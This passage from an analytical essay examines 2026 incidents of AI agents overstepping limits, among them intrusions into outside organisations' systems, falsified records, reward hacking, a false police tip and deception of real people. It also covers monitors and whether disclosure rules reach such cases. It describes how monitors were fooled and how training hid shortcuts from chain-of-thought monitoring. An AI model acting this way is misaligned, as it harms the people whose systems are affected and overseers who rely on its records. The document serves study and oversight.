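R depends heavily on who is responding. OpenAI began stopping its test runs five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, whereas a government would have to investigate, agree on a policy and enforce it. In a three-month window, companies' emergency procedures would matter much more than legislation. If a dangerous AI waits until it can take over, as Kokotajlo expects, its first alarming act will be the takeover itself, and W will be close to zero, too short for any response.

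### How well agents have hidden so far

The most useful evidence on this question is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the first half of 2026. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, drawn from METR's own tests, public documents and companies' private reports. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the main complaint about the blackmail studies doesn't apply.

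METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within its task, while one in the highest resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

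Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if companies had applied it. That is good news about D, but it depends heavily on companies running the monitoring. OpenAI already had such a monitor in July and wasn't running it on the tests that led to the break-in.

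The catalogue is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included only the ones that looked most interesting. It also can't rule out that an agent has hidden successfully, since one that erased all its traces would not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them to themselves.

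METR first compiled the catalogue for a wider assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company actively looking for it. They were much worse at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering.

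The agents' aims seemed limited too. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did anything egregious to gain long-term power. This is roughly the pattern of small, failed deceptions that Shah predicted.

This evidence goes out of date quickly. In May, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified part of their own records. Investigators can therefore no longer take an agent's records at face value, which will make D longer. In this case they could still reconstruct much of what had happened, so the attack doesn't show that agents can escape detection.

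### How training can remove the signs

Hopes for quick detection rest largely on monitoring models' chain of thought. METR found that the four companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so an agent with a hard task has to leave reasoning that a monitor can read. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

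In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers described monitoring agents' written reasoning as promising. As they scaled up reinforcement learning, agents cheated in more complex ways that were harder to detect, and the researchers doubted that people checking by hand could keep up.

A developer can damage this source of warnings by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score in a way its designers didn't want.

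Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while the features of its answers that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

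A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up shortcuts and losing the reward they bring, or it can keep the reward by taking shortcuts without writing about them. The penalty seems to have taught this model mostly to stop writing about them. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

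The result could be misleading. As a rough illustration, if the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had improved slightly, and someone who only searched for the usual words would wrongly conclude that it had improved a lot. The company could sincerely report that its model was behaving better while D was getting longer.

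Google's run was small and wasn't part of any model it released, so it can't show how much today's products conceal. Google also says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But the penalty in this run was unintentional, which exposes a weakness in METR's evidence. That evidence included companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and such statements don't rule out doing so unintentionally.

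The released model gives some grounds for both hope and worry. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, its reasoning is readable by default. It can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. It is also much more likely than earlier Gemini models to notice that someone is testing it. In one passage it rejected a hijack on the grounds that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Rejecting the hijack was a good outcome, but the reason it gave leaves open what it would do if it didn't expect to appear in a paper.

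### How fast the window might shrink

W depends partly on how quickly AI goes from doing something alarming to doing something irreversible. Nobody has measured that. The closest available measure is probably the record of how well AI can hack, kept by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

AISI estimates the length of task that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the revised trend. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, this length would have grown by about 40% in the 70 days between the agents' first message and OpenAI's disclosure.

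AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Two results from 2026 show the change more vividly.

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Network | Small, with weak defences | Hardened |
| Planned way in | Yes, an attack of 32 steps | None |
| Most successful model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete solutions | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |
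| People defending the network | None | None |

AISI estimated that the April range would take a person 20 hours. No model had finished it before, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. AISI cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the result does not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and says it would need harder ranges to find out.

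AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on its first try, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The model did its own security research during the test, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

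GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, failed the December test every time. GPT-6 Astra, which came between it and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs it finished. By September 28, about a month after OpenAI published its full account of the break-in, AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra. A response designed around what the July agents could do would have been outdated almost as soon as the facts were public. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a 70-day delay is tolerable.

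The December result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though still no login credentials, according to an AISI admission that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI regards its results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

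The ranges also measure what models can do when told to attack, not whether they would choose to. Hacking may be a poor guide to other abilities too, because it is easy to check whether an attack worked, and METR found that agents were strongest on tasks whose results are easy to check. It also found that stealth was one of their weaknesses. If agents' hacking continues to improve faster than their ability to hide, people will still see signs of dangerous systems but will have less time to respond.

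There is some evidence that more capable systems can also be more conspicuous. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier, less capable OpenAI models.

AISI thinks comparable hacking abilities may appear in 2027 in models that anyone can download, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. No company could then withdraw such a model or monitor its use. If the forecast is right, the deadline for preventing misuse by controlling access would fall between one and thirteen months after the December test. Defenders could still repair their own systems after that.

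### What would settle it

Nobody can measure W for a catastrophe without letting it happen, but D is much easier to measure. Testers could play misbehaving agents inside AI companies, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, without telling the people who handle the alerts, and record how long each attempt went unnoticed. AISI has a team that tests companies' internal monitors. If companies allowed such exercises with each new generation of models and published the times, outsiders could see whether detection was keeping up.

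Companies could also run their newest monitors over old records. Each incident they found late would give a true value of D, and together these incidents would show how much a catalogue like METR's leaves out. If the late discoveries were few and minor, the optimists' case would be much stronger. The method fails if an agent has altered the records convincingly, so companies would need copies that agents can't reach.

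The best available substitute for W is to assess regularly how close agents are to a deployment that people couldn't shut down. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. If agents can still manage only small, fragile deployments then, Cotra's forecast that they could keep a hidden operation going by the end of February 2027 will look too early. If they can hide a large deployment from an active investigation, much of the window for that danger will already have passed.

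A single agent that hid serious misconduct for months while good monitors were running would be strong evidence that warnings can come too late. Finding no such agent would be weaker evidence that they come in time, because an agent that hides its misconduct well looks the same from outside as one that behaves well. Tests with planted misconduct are useful mainly because the testers know what there is to find.

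## Do companies disclose what they find?

Most of what outsiders know about misbehaving agents in 2026 comes from AI companies that chose to publish it, usually at a time they picked. Still, the year's main incidents reached the public in several ways.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Victim, without knowing whose agents they were |
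| OpenAI's staff see earlier signs of the same behaviour | Late May and June 27 | August 26 | Company |
| Claude gets into three outside organisations | From April | July 30 | Company |
| Claude deceives real people in a British government test | By early August | August 4 | Evaluator |
| Claude gets into outside systems in a fourth case | January | September 9 | Company |
| OpenAI's agents use a German website as a message board | Over about two months | September | Press |
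| Claude sends the police a false tip | July 18 | By October 9 | Victim, after Anthropic had told it |
| Claude oversteps its limits on other real websites | Various dates | October 9 | Company |

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have caught the intruder and announced the intrusion without help. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly before Anthropic did, but they knew about the tip only because Anthropic had told them. Companies could probably have hidden most of these incidents, at least for a while.

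The British case is an exception because AISI ran the test and could announce the result itself. According to Liu and Gold of CNN, AISI reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Three intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. On July 21, OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and started searching its records of past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It told those organisations on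 July 27 and the public on July 30.

Irregular, an outside firm that works with Anthropic, had supplied the tests. Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network, and a misunderstanding between the two firms had left it with internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. This is the best evidence that voluntary disclosure can work, because probably nobody would have found out if Anthropic had said nothing.

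The July post also interpreted the events fairly kindly. It listed how they differed from OpenAI's and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, after a more careful study, Anthropic withdrew much of this.

| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
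| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that 15 real systems ran, while believing it was in a simulation | Had clear evidence that the internet was real; in reruns it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real | May have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns |

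Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed, and blamed its wish to publish quickly. Publishing quickly still seems to have been a good decision. If Anthropic had waited for the full analysis, the public would have known nothing for another six weeks, and other companies would have had less reason to search their own records. But people tend to remember the first account. The July post cited the internal model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism", and the September study largely undermined that reason.

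Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident. In August, before METR's investigation had properly begun, staff collecting records to share with METR found test runs that the search had overlooked. One contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude read the flagged ones. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that relies on Claude might miss incidents. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because that model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything around it was simulated.

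More than seven months passed between the January intrusion and its disclosure, and for most of that time nobody at Anthropic knew about it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact, and that tests run by outside firms were the largest gap. The post also describes two problems that had no victim to report them, so outsiders could learn of them only from the company. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. Some training runs had also accidentally graded a model's chain of thought, as Google's did.

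### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Writing as if it were a member of the public, it said it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The message went to spam, and no investigator saw it.

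Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic told it not to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid sending forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* makes Claude look more disobedient by confusing this case with another test, in which Anthropic had told the same model to stop before submitting forms and it submitted several by mistake.

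Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and planned to publish on October 9. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police announced it first in the interests of transparency and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic didn't know what its model had done. The company is responsible for the whole delay, which it would have shortened by monitoring the model better and by telling the police sooner once it knew.

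The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also run commands on an outside server, reached data that normally required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

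Some details came out anyway. According to UA.News, the *New York Times* cited anonymous sources in reporting that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

Anthropic said all these cases had minimal real-world impact. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the harm, but they objected strongly to an AI presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder. Both judgements are reasonable, but Anthropic's report included only its own. When a company assesses its own incidents and leaves out the names, outsiders can't easily ask the people affected whether they agree.

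### Why the most open company looks worst

By October, someone following the news could easily have concluded that Claude misbehaved more than other models. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents gives the same impression.

| Where METR got the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| One OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared it anonymously | 2 |

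Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 incidents on METR's list that came from public documents, including 13 about Claude Mythos Preview. None of the 24 came from Google or Meta. Both companies took part in the assessment for which METR compiled the list, so either could have supplied one of the anonymous cases, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

METR included every public incident that a company had described in enough detail. A developer could therefore keep its models off this part of the list by describing their faults vaguely, not disclosing them, or never looking for them. The numbers measure how much each company published, so they are almost useless for ranking the companies by safety. METR's staff hand-picked its own 18 cases, so those can't be used to rank the companies either.

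The more likely a company is to find and publish its incidents, the more its silence should reassure people. To use invented numbers, suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a company had a serious incident last year. If the company would notice 50% of such incidents and publish 20% of those it noticed, the public would hear about only 10%, and silence should lower people's estimate only to 47%. If it would notice 90% and publish 90% of those, silence should lower the estimate to about 16%. A quiet year at a company with no record of publishing its failures is therefore very weak evidence that it had none.

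Disclosure can also bring lawsuits and bad press. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI says the suit is without merit, and Anthropic's report on its own tests led to headlines about a fake murder witness. Critics are entitled to complain about such incidents, but if they criticize only the companies that publish them, other companies will learn not to disclose their own.

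Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for reporting on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it publishes and when. If it makes those criteria public and follows them, people will be able to infer more from its silence, because they will know what it would have disclosed. OpenAI has also moved towards publishing smaller cases. In September it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026).

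### Who sets the terms for outside investigators

Outside investigators could tell the public what a company leaves out. So far, though, the companies have decided what they may look at.

OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen more broadly, some of which they had already seen. METR needed OpenAI's models to get through so much text, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to them.

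OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13 and to seven questions about what the agents did and why. METR had proposed close equivalents of six of the questions in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded.

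As a result, the investigators' questions covered the period that included June 27 but not the most damaging fact about OpenAI's own conduct, its responders' decision that day to let the test continue. The public knows of that decision only from OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. The admission is easy to believe because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has established whether there were other decisions like it.

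OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the terms of the agreement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report and removed details of how the internal model was trained and used. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording.

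METR had made larger concessions in its spring assessment of four companies' agents. Any of the companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. All four companies stayed, but allowing silent withdrawal is a serious flaw in a method meant to inform the public. A company with alarming results has the most reason to withdraw, and readers would never know that it had taken part. The underlying problem, as a reader of METR's summary pointed out, is that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

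Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders criticise its conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside it. In a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to technical staff and some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

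METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows why such access is useful. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still hasn't seen those examples, but it knows from the review that they reflect badly on Anthropic's monitoring.

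For its investigation of the four intrusions, METR obtained much better terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

Both companies have since agreed to let outsiders work inside them for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

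| Arrangement (2026) | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot with four companies | Strongest internal models and some private information | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but not block the final report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site, 18 days of events, seven questions | Could redact anything non-public except the terms |
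| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Six people with access like employees' | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four organisations inside OpenAI, from November | A separate agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

An on-site examiner can notice things that a company never labels as an incident. At OpenAI, an examiner might have seen the message board in May and told the company's leaders, who apparently didn't know about it. But AI assessors are still less independent than bank examiners, because a bank can't choose its examiner or decline to have one. AI assessors know that if a company dislikes what they write, it could let the agreement lapse.

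### When silence is reasonable

Withholding details of a finding can protect people. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

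The case for withholding the methods is very strong. Organisations can't replace their cryptography overnight, and even the two companies don't expect to finish moving to newer standards until the first half of 2027. Until then, anyone who learned the methods might be able to use them. Even the announcement carries some risk, since attackers who know that a weakness exists have more reason to look for it. According to Axios, as relayed in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, the problem is how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who would misuse AI. The companies announced that the weaknesses exist, pointed to the remedy and withheld the rest, which seems about right.

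However, outsiders have to trust the companies about how serious the findings are. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research. The joint statement suggests that the companies are continuing, on the grounds that stopping wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Nobody without access to the findings can judge who is right. Britain's cybersecurity agency has provided a partial check. After a briefing from the United States, it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

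Withholding the dates is harder to justify. The dates would show how long the companies and the government waited before telling everyone else, and the joint statement gives no separate reason for keeping them secret. They might help rivals work out which models made the discoveries, but that is as much a commercial reason for secrecy as a safety one.

The same distinction applies to ordinary incidents. Companies often have good reasons not to explain how an agent got into a system or whose system it was, but those reasons rarely justify withholding whether something happened, when, and how much harm it did. OpenAI's redactions about its internal model fall in between. The details may be valuable to competitors, but they may also help explain the attack, since OpenAI itself found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour that led to it.

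### Counting what stays inside

The dispute over disclosure is about what fraction of the serious incidents known to companies is published, and how quickly. The public record includes only the published incidents, so the total is unknown. Embedded assessors could provide it without revealing any secrets by publishing, once or twice a year, how many serious incidents a company had recorded, how many it had made public, and how long each one took. They would need to use their own definition of a serious incident, since a company could otherwise improve its record by reclassifying the embarrassing ones.

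Assessors could also estimate how many incidents the company had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Anthropic accidentally did something similar when it searched twice for intrusions. The first search found three, and the much larger second search found those three and one more. If the searches had been independent, this would suggest that there were about four in total. But both relied on AI to read the transcripts, and staff already knew about all four intrusions when they ran the second search. A search by METR, using its own tools and without first seeing Anthropic's list, would be a much better test.

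If assessors found that Anthropic and OpenAI published nearly all their serious incidents within a few weeks of discovery, people could reasonably rely on voluntary disclosure from those two companies. A growing number of unpublished incidents, or repeated requests to delay reports, would mean that the arrangement had stopped working. Neither result would be much evidence about developers that admit no assessors. For those companies, the most informative evidence would be an incident revealed by a victim, an employee or a reporter, along with records showing that the company had already known about it.

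## Does the law make them disclose it?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. State officials say that the law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if it had, the public would not have learned of the break-in from the report, because these reports are confidential.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a handful of models are that large, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Every such developer must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails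 to report for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The full text, which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Stolen weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
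- Catastrophe: harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- Deception: a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

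The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely checks its records can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. Anthropic did not find its January intrusion until August, so even if SB 53 had covered that incident, a report in August could have been on time.

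The reporting requirement covers incidents involving internal models, and the report has to state whether the incident was associated with internal use. It excludes most near misses, because deception is the only category of incident that can apply before anyone suffers harm.

### Who gets to read the reports

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to security and trade secrets.

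Starting in 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly, anonymised summary that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1. If OpenAI had filed a report about Hugging Face in early August, legislators might have read five months later that an unnamed developer had lost control of a model.

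The Legislature says the reports are secret because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but not to withhold the company's name permanently. California requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, as KQED points out, but has no similar rule for a company whose model broke into someone else's systems.

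SB 53 does require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. But a company doesn't have to publish that summary for a model it never releases. The internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would therefore appear only in the internal risk summaries that OpenAI sends to the state, normally every three months, and those are confidential too.

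### Why the break-in did not count

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Category | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own network | They never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers, and nobody was hurt |
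| Catastrophe | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Deaths, injuries or damage on anything like the required scale |
| Loss of control | Agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Agents falsified parts of their records | Whether this subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and whether it showed a greater catastrophic risk |

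Snow was clearly right about the first three categories. The catastrophe category is particularly strict, because even an attack that involves the conduct the law describes counts only if the harm is enormous.

Whether the deception category applies is much less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so an agent that falsified its records during the test was arguably doing something the test was not meant to produce.

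The better argument for Snow's conclusion is that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A scorer measures what a model can do and doesn't restrain it, so fooling one may not amount to subverting a control. But these agents expected the scorer to check for cheating, which is a form of monitoring. The law doesn't specify how much a catastrophic risk must increase to count as "materially" greater. OpenAI's later statement that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models would support a claim that this incident was serious enough to meet that standard.

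Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the falsified records, so the state gave its answer before the public had the evidence most relevant to the one arguable category. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may amend its report, but the law doesn't require it to.

In practice, the developer decides first whether an event qualifies, and the state may never hear of events the developer rules out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

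### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had written a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after opposition from much of the industry, including OpenAI's leaders. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

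Wiener is probably right. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI could have disputed whether the event met that last condition, but it would have had a harder time than under SB 53. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident.

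That report would have gone to the attorney general, though, so the public still might not have heard about it. A yearly audit might also have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks. The strongest claim for the bill comes from Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI, who says it would have given California an earlier start on setting up mandatory audits.

The state replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general principle, since an employee at any company might fall for a fraudulent email. In this break-in, however, the attacker was the company's own model. A legislature can write that distinction into a definition, and federal agencies have since done so in voluntary guidance.

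### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. But a shorter deadline helps only if the event is reportable, and a KPMG comparison (2026) shows that New York defines catastrophic risk by the same three kinds of dangerous conduct as California.

Illinois addressed verification instead. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, five days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Mondaq describes the law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could find incidents that a company had misclassified or overlooked, if they have access to its internal records.

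The European Union's rules start at a tenth of the American computing threshold, so they cover more models. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on severity. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and of all these rules, this one probably comes closest to covering the break-in.

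OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026. But GovAI finds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so it might not cover an incident involving only an unreleased model. It also doesn't cover most near misses.

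Britain has no equivalent duty. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the country's AI rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### Promises without a legal duty

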